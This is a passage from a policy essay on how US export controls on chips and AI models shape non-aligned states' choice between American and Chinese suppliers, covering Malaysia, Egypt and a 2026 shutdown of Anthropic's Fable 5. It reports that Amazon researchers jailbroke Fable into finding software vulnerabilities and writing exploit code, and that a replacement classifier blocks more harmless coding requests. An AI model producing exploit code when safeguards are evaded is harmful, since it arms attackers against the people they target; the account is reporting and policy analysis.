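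Suppose a standard requires every camera system to store each face it detects for 90 days and check it against a police watch list, but does not require a record of who searched the database. A ministry that copies the standard into a tender would get this design from any bidder, whether Huawei, NEC or a Swedish company. A more careful bidder could add a search log, but it would cost money and earn no points in the tender. The standard would determine how long the police can look back and how easily anyone can check on them, even if no Chinese equipment entered the country.

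Export controls can't stop this, because the standards are public documents. The controls have even made it harder for American companies to offer an alternative. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they were allowed to discuss technology in standards committees where Huawei's staff were present, and some held back. In June 2020 BIS allowed them to share lower-level technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. It extended the permission to other listed organisations in September 2022, almost three years after listing Hikvision.

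## How chip controls affect the choice of AI hardware

Camera networks can run on ordinary chips, but training a large AI model takes thousands of the world's fastest processors. Most of these come from Nvidia, an American company that uses a Taiwanese manufacturer. A government that cannot get them has few alternatives, and the most likely is Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Huawei's telecom business had already spread across the developing world through cheap equipment and state credit.

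### From a China rule to a worldwide one

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips. Exporters needed a licence to sell China chips that were both very fast and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections for Chinese customers, and the controls did not cover these chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules so that a slow connection no longer exempted a fast chip.

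From 17 November 2023, the United States required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were for an office in Singapore. It also required one for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Egypt. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were not on that list, so a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

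In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put every country into one of three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have bought AI chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most of the world would have been in the middle tier, with a cap on purchases.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000. The default cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP over three years, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

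Companies in the middle tier could get more chips by meeting American requirements. *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary, describes the rule as giving access to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". These were mostly measures against theft and diversion, such as guarding servers and vetting staff, and had little to do with how a buyer's AI would treat the public. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, points out that Egypt, an old American military partner, could never have expected a place in the top tier. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, didn't get one either.

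Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear for the next 18 months which parts still applied. The caps never took effect, so no buyer can have turned to Huawei because it had used up its quota, but some may have looked for a second supplier because they expected a quota.

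In the same week, BIS tried to make Huawei's Ascend chips a less attractive substitute. It first said in guidance that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Commerce Department then changed the wording to an alert about the risks of using them, according to the trade site Developing Telecoms. Officials reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology without the necessary licence to make the chips. Buyers of foreign encryption in the 1990s never had this problem, because Washington did not claim authority over German or Israeli programs.

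In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to guidance of 31 May 2026 reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* names Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where that requirement mattered.

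### The rule of November 2026

Those restrictions left a gap. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

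The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The requirement excludes recipients with an American headquarters or parent, and exporters only have to report sales to them.

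The other part, an end-use control, applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what to show a user next, are exempt.

Four invented data centres show how the parts combine.

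| Data centre | Customer | Licence for new advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 15 million TPP | Yes, because of the end use |
| French-owned, in France | A Chinese company renting 15 million TPP | Yes, because of the end use |

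The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Nvidia's flagship chip of 2025 has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them reach the threshold, and a fixed threshold will apply to installations with fewer and fewer chips as chips get faster. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between data centres that share workloads over a network. If one company rents 8 million TPP in each of two such data centres, the rule counts 16 million.

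The end-use control also applies after chips are sold. A Malaysian owner who bought Nvidia chips in 2024 and now wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

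American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, helped customers get around chip controls. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

For a non-aligned government, the exemption for American companies may matter more than the licence requirement. A Malaysian hospital can use Nvidia chips without anyone applying for a licence if it rents them from an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. A Malaysian operator that wants to own the same hardware has to wait for American officials to approve the purchase. The rule therefore favours American cloud services over local ones. This suits buyers who only want computing power, but gives those who want to own the hardware a new reason to consider Huawei.

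### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had the most visible data-centre boom to protect, with nearly $100 billion invested since 2021. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He promised to inform all 117 approved projects and to ask American officials how the licences would work for data centres that serve third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips.

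A day later a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments with customs and enforcement agencies, as Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Since July 2025 Malaysian exporters have had to notify the authorities before sending American AI chips abroad, but officials had no proper record of who had imported the chips, which made the review difficult. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies buying Nvidia chips in Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

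Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set limits on this cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar accepted conditions on American companies but rejected any that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said the American condition required American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule mainly restricts chips coming into Malaysia, so Anwar may have been referring to other terms in the trade talks. Either way, Malaysia follows American rules for American goods but does not apply them to goods from other countries.

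Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project. Neither minister threatened to replace Nvidia with Huawei. This was one government's position after less than two weeks, and Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have their own industries and dealings with China to consider.

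### Malaysia's two plans for Huawei chips

Malaysia had already come close to choosing Huawei twice, both times before the new rule.

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units by 2026 and use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported that Malaysia had distanced itself from the plan by the next day. Teo's office retracted her remarks without explanation, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

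The trade ministry then said the plan belonged to a private company, Skyvast, and was not a government project. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* cites Teo's statement that the first system ran on only eight Ascend chips. Huawei said it had not sold any in Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with Teo's account unless the chips were on loan or came from another supplier. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, nevertheless treated the announcement as proof that the United States had been right to drop the Diffusion Rule.

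The second plan is larger and more serious. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a national AI system worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C, which American officials had named in their 2025 warning. No foreign government had previously defied that warning in public or openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

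Telekom Malaysia, the state-owned operator, won the tender to run the system. The company already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, while its AI computing service runs on Nvidia, according to *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026). The government had signed nothing when these reports appeared.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

When Egypt invited bids for government AI data centres in 2026, Huawei offered 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training models and 600 more chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, for running them. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* that Huawei proposed to finish in 12 months. The US State Department began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, hoping to have it ready before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo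 on 1 September.

Days after Xi's visit to Cairo, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, a 200-megawatt facility worth $1 billion that will use Nvidia technology. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, written for the American-funded broadcaster Alhurra, counts this as a win for the United States. Cyprus News Agency's *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026) describes the project only as a plan. Tanner, in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*, reports that the three companies have agreed to build what may be the same facility.

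If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, Huawei's 2,008 chips would use 4 megawatts, a fiftieth of the 200 megawatts planned for the Nvidia facility. Filling the Nvidia facility would take about 100,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. That is three times the announced value of the whole project, so the first phase may be much smaller than 200 megawatts.

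The Nvidia facility may not replace the project that Huawei bid for, which was for the government's own systems. A state that wants a commercial data centre on American chips might still buy a small data centre from Huawei for its ministries. Either way, Egypt got an American offer within weeks of the news that Huawei was bidding.

### Refused buyers and buyers who wanted a second supplier

The displacement rate counts only buyers whom a control took away from the controlled supplier. None of the three known cases clearly qualifies.

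| Case | Access to Nvidia chips at the time | Why Huawei came up | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | No licence needed | A private company's project with Huawei | Retraction within a day |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | No licence needed | Control over national data | Still undecided in mid-September 2026 |
| Egypt, August 2026 | Possible, probably with a licence | An open tender | Plan for a separate or replacement facility with Nvidia technology |

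Malaysia considered Huawei while it could still buy freely from Nvidia, as its national operator was already doing. Egypt had been on the American licensing list since 2023, although the list's status was uncertain after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. There is no public record of the United States refusing a shipment to Egypt's government. Both governments appear to have wanted a second supplier.

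Controls could still have influenced Malaysian officials indirectly. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand, so the officials had more than a year to prepare. A buyer who expects to be refused may go to a rival first, and comparing dates alone would wrongly count that buyer as someone who just wanted a second supplier. To test for this influence, a researcher would need to know whether officials mentioned the draft when they discussed Huawei, or whether Malaysia's interest in Huawei grew after the news. The available accounts of the 2026 plan mention data control and American law rather than the draft.

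Chinese companies operating in third countries are the clearest examples of buyers refused chips, but this debate concerns non-aligned states. The data centre operators that rent space to those companies are more relevant. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese tenants may have empty halls, which it could ask Huawei to fill. Doing so would expose it to the American warning about Ascend chips and could endanger its supply of Nvidia hardware, so it has reason to look for other tenants first.

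Displacement would be clear if a Malaysian or Indonesian operator applied for a licence under the November rule, failed to get one in time and then signed with Huawei. The rule is too new for this to have happened often.

### How scarce the substitutes are

American officials who defend the controls argue that most buyers who are refused American chips will never find a substitute, because Huawei can't make enough. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China.

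Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had called the controls a failure a month earlier. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the motive and the government support to catch up. Both men had an interest in their conclusions, since Huang wanted to sell the restricted chips and Kessler had to justify restricting them.

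The United States has imposed two kinds of chip control with opposite effects on Huawei's ability to compete in third countries. A ban on selling chips to Chinese companies sends those customers, and their money, to Huawei, which makes it a stronger competitor over time. A ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can make, which stops it from filling large orders from those countries now.

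Huawei's AI chips are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei lists the peak speed of its Ascend 950DT as 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. Nvidia's 2025 flagship can do about 15 quadrillion, and Nvidia said the generation it planned to ship in 2026 would reach 35 quadrillion in training. Huawei makes up for some of the gap by connecting many more chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared the two companies' large systems in April 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported their approximate prices.

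| Large AI systems, April 2025 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed (quadrillion operations a second, 16-bit) | 300 | 180 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Reported price | $8.2 million | about $3 million |
| Price per quadrillion operations a second | about $27,000 | about $17,000 |

Huawei's system was faster overall, but it cost over 60 percent more for the same amount of computing and used more than twice the electricity. Adeli expects Huawei's Egyptian bid to be cheaper than any American one. It may be if Chinese state banks or Huawei itself subsidised it, as they did with telecom equipment, but the 2025 prices are no reason to expect a lower bid.

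Volume is the bigger obstacle. Stan equates all 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid with a few hundred of Nvidia's best. If they were all 950-series chips, they would total about 16 million TPP, only a third more than the amount the November rule treats as significant when a single data centre rents it to Chinese companies. Ascend would therefore fail the American legal test of foreign availability on quantity alone for almost any large buyer.

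Huawei's position has improved, though. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, but only of its second-best model, because it was making too few of the 910C. A year later it offered Egypt about the same number of a chip better than the 910C. The head of its Latin American cloud business has said the company is studying whether to sell the new chips there. As of late August 2026, Huawei still had no confirmed export of Ascend chips, and its 950 line remained in limited production.

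Malaysia would be harder to supply than Egypt. If it spent a quarter of its 2 billion ringgit on systems like the one in the table, at the 2025 price, it would need about 5,800 chips, almost three times as many as Huawei offered Egypt. Every chip sent to Malaysia would be one fewer for Chinese AI companies. The Chinese government might accept that to win a first foreign government customer, but supplying dozens of countries would take many more chips away from those companies.

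Delivery times are harder to compare. Huawei promised Egypt a working system in a year but has never completed such a project abroad. Nvidia has, but buyers in the five countries must now also wait for a licence. The Diffusion Rule's status was uncertain for 18 months, and a ministry whose budget expires at the end of the year may prefer a slower chip with a firm delivery date.

Trade with the Gulf also supports the scarcity argument. Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a disclosed value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, the face-recognition company. For the most powerful computing systems, both countries turned to American suppliers. Chinese companies couldn't make these systems in quantity and sold very few of them.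 The American government also made Nvidia chips easier for the Emirates to get. According to Adeli, it moved the country into the same licensing group as its core allies in July 2026.

### What a chip can carry

The same AI chip can run a medical model or a system for tracking dissidents, and the chip has few defaults that affect the people those systems are used on. The main exceptions are features that let outsiders monitor or control the chip. American legislators have proposed requiring location checks in exported chips, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The United States would see a location check as a safeguard against smuggling, but a foreign ministry might see it as a way for Washington to monitor its country's computers.

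Other values come from whoever operates the data centre. The available accounts of Malaysia's plan cite the Cloud Act as a concern. That 2018 law lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when it is stored abroad. The concern is reasonable, but the law applies to the company that holds the data, and Nvidia would not hold any if Telekom Malaysia bought its chips and ran them itself. The Cloud Act is therefore a reason not to rent from an American cloud company, the option for which the November rule required no licence. Chinese law could place similar demands on Huawei if it ran the service, as Philippine legislators pointed out about its cameras.

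Software and contracts matter more than the choice of chip. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* describes the data centres in the Egyptian tender as intended for military, surveillance and other government uses. According to *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026), a commentary critical of the Chinese offer, Huawei's partner iFlyTek would supply tools that identify people and vehicles using the national population database. If so, these tools could change how the Egyptian state treats its citizens far more than the choice between Ascend and Nvidia could. They would also work on American chips, and the Egyptian government asked for surveillance capacity before Huawei offered any.

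Switching from American to Huawei chips makes a system less safe for the public only if the ministry running it, the software or the rules change too. For example, an American consortium that includes Microsoft might refuse to host face recognition for the police, or it might agree to do so to win the contract. Public accounts of the American counter-offer do not make clear which it would do.

Adeli lists what a chip supplier may later provide, including technical support, cloud design, security systems and the next generation of hardware. Lock-in makes those later sales easier. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt it to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a system called CANN. A ministry that trains its staff on CANN will find it expensive to switch back to CUDA. Telekom Malaysia, with Nvidia in its AI service and Huawei in its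 cloud network, would need engineers who know both companies' systems. Like Ethiopia's telecom operator, it would be paying for a second system partly to keep the first supplier from taking its business for granted.

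## How model controls affect the choice of AI models

A ministry that owns no AI chips can still use a leading model by sending questions over the internet to the developer's data centre. This saves the cost of hardware, but the developer or its government can end the service at any moment. In June 2026 the United States used export controls for the first time to cut off a commercial AI model already in public use. The shutdown lasted 19 days and led politicians in several countries to ask whether they needed another supplier.

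### From the letter of 12 June to the return of 1 July

On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few selected partners could use it, for defensive security work.

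On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own American offices. The letter did not cover Anthropic's other models.

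Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Mythos to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

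The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company developed the classifier in close cooperation with the government. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique that had caused the alarm, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

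Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. His letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw and DW described, listed Anthropic's commitments, such as proactively looking for security problems. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

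A Brazilian programmer who used Fable in July therefore got a default that the US government had helped set, much as foreign buyers of American software did in the 1990s. Unlike the 40-bit limit, the Fable classifier applies to everyone and mainly inconveniences users, and it may protect the people an attacker would target.

### Contested accounts of the trigger

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, set off the dispute. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

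Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from sources familiar with Amazon (Fortune, 2026), who add that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) leaves open whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. According to The Decoder, executives of other technology companies also raised concerns.

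The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company, whereas an Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

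Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had the most to gain from the result.

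Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. Some observers suspected a grudge was behind the order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over contract terms. Sacks denied any connection, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order.

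If Anthropic's tests are right, the control could not keep the abilities in Amazon's report from anyone, since a Chinese model also had them. The same is not true of the full abilities of Mythos. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Moonshot's newer and stronger model, Kimi K3, on 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Foreign availability was therefore high for the abilities in Amazon's report but low for the one that officials said they feared.

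Foreign customers could not learn from this how to avoid the next shutdown. The order set out no test for models to pass, and it took two weeks of private negotiation to establish what would satisfy the US government.

### Why access over the internet was a new object of control

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Weights fit easily into export law because people can send them abroad like any other file. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Fable's users never receive its weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and return the answers.

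Until June 2026, BIS had not treated this kind of service as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using cloud software from abroad was outside the rules if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use. The November 2026 chip rule controlled the chips themselves, so it did not have to classify renting computing power as an export.

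The letter of 12 June relied partly on the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases any technology. BIS said in 2016 that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The rule also exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

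Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, each answer transfers a little of the technology. The essay argues that distillation should be treated no differently from object code, which has never been a controlled release merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct the program.

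*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also considers the argument that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. This could justify blocking such answers, but it would justify stopping a foreigner from using Fable to tidy a spreadsheet only if Anthropic's filters could not tell the two kinds of request apart, which was the point in dispute.

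The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using that rule to require licences for foreigners everywhere. Is-informed letters usually concern named customers or risky types of sale, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the legal question is no longer urgent but remains unresolved.

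Tech Policy Press points out that export rules developed around single transfers of an identifiable item, whereas an online model is a continuous service. When BIS restricts chips, a data centre in Malaysia loses its next shipment but keeps running the chips it has, while restricting access to a model stops the work that depends on it the same day.

### What other governments and companies made of it

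The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call". The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it disappeared.

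Kohli (2026), an Indian commentator, made the same case to a non-aligned audience in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, which the broadcaster NDTV published two days after the letter. Kohli argued that businesses had lost overnight a model they had built their work on. Kohli's "sovereign AI" means AI that a country controls itself, including the models, the data and the computers that run them.

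Others thought the reaction overblown. Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate weapon against Europe. The letter's terms support this, since they treated a French bank and a Chinese one alike and shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Buyers still have little reason to be reassured, because an accidental shutdown is as disruptive as an intended one and harder to prevent through diplomacy.

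Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of denial was enough to make Europe, Russia and China each pay for their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though Europe had been an American ally for decades.

Few countries can respond to AI controls on that scale. The cost of training a leading model grows two- to threefold or more each year, and the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries negotiate guaranteed access, cooperate regionally, keep domestic control of the machines that run models, and keep in reserve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware.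 In practice, the cheapest way for a middle-sized country to get sovereign AI is to run a model that somebody else has trained, and many of the best free ones are Chinese.

Suppliers quickly saw an opportunity. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model, Fugu Ultra, as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to the ban.

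The ban may explain the slogans and perhaps the release dates. But developers need weeks or months to build and test a model, so Rio cannot have decided to adapt Qwen on Friday evening and finished by Sunday. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think now build on Qwen, but both governments' researchers had made that choice in 2025. By December of that year, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had already described Chinese open-weight models as widely adopted around the world.

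These cases are better evidence of hedging before the shutdown than of displacement caused by it. They also show that a state can hedge by downloading a Chinese model such as Qwen while keeping its American subscriptions.

### Whether the shutdown moved users

Several commentators believe that model controls have pushed customers toward other suppliers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published the claim that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns more generally that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch, even to inferior products, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but users of Chinese models had several other reasons to choose them.

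The most common evidence comes from OpenRouter, a platform developers use to send requests to many different models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026.

Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week before the shutdown, which weakens the case that the ban caused their rise. If their share had risen evenly from 2 to 61 percent over the 18 months to June 2026, it would have gained about three-quarters of a percentage point each week, or about two points over the 19 days of the shutdown. A rise of that size during the shutdown would therefore not be evidence that the ban had an effect.

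The percentages may also have different denominators, since one describes all traffic and the other describes the leading models. If the leading models carried 60 percent of the traffic, for example, and 61 percent of that went to Chinese models, Chinese models would have about 37 percent of the whole platform's traffic, plus any traffic that went to smaller Chinese models.

Price was a strong motive throughout. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models since early 2025 to low prices and improving quality. A developer who processes millions of documents may choose the cheapest adequate model without ever considering Fable, one of the most expensive.

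OpenRouter's data covers developers who want to switch easily between models, so its users change models unusually quickly. The data excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and ministries that run Qwen on their own servers. Some of the traffic comes from Americans. The data can show a change in developers' habits within days, but it provides very little evidence of what governments decide.

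Official Chinese figures have a different weakness. In July 2026 an official put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, or more than one for every person alive, according to *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. But one company's automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, and a download does not mean anybody used it.

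The shutdown itself probably caused little displacement, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch that evening to Anthropic's previous models or GPT-5.5, neither of which needed a licence. In the encryption case every American supplier faced the same limit, but in June 2026 the nearest substitutes for the controlled product were also American. The effect on longer contracts could be larger, because a government choosing a system for ten years cares more about the risk of future restrictions than about this shutdown.

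Because Anthropic cut off Americans as well, better data could separate the effect of fearing future controls from other reasons for switching to Chinese models. American and foreign users lost Fable on the same day and saw the same prices and new releases, including GLM-5.2, but only foreign users had reason to think that a future licence requirement would be aimed at them. Suppose that Chinese models' share of requests rose from 40 to 44 percent among American accounts between early June and August, and from 50 to 57 percent among foreign ones. The four-point rise among Americans would reflect price, quality and the general trend. The extra three points among foreigners would be an estimate of the effect of fearing future controls, provided that the Chinese share had been changing at the same rate in both groups beforehand.

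To find out who had used Fable, which models they switched to and whether they came back in July, researchers would need weekly usage figures by country and model, and ideally the history of individual accounts. Governments' choices would need a separate test based on tenders and contracts. For example, if a ministry's draft tender listed only American models in May and added an open-weight option in July, with a note about licensing, that would be better evidence of the controls' effect than any share of tokens.

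### What open weights free a buyer from

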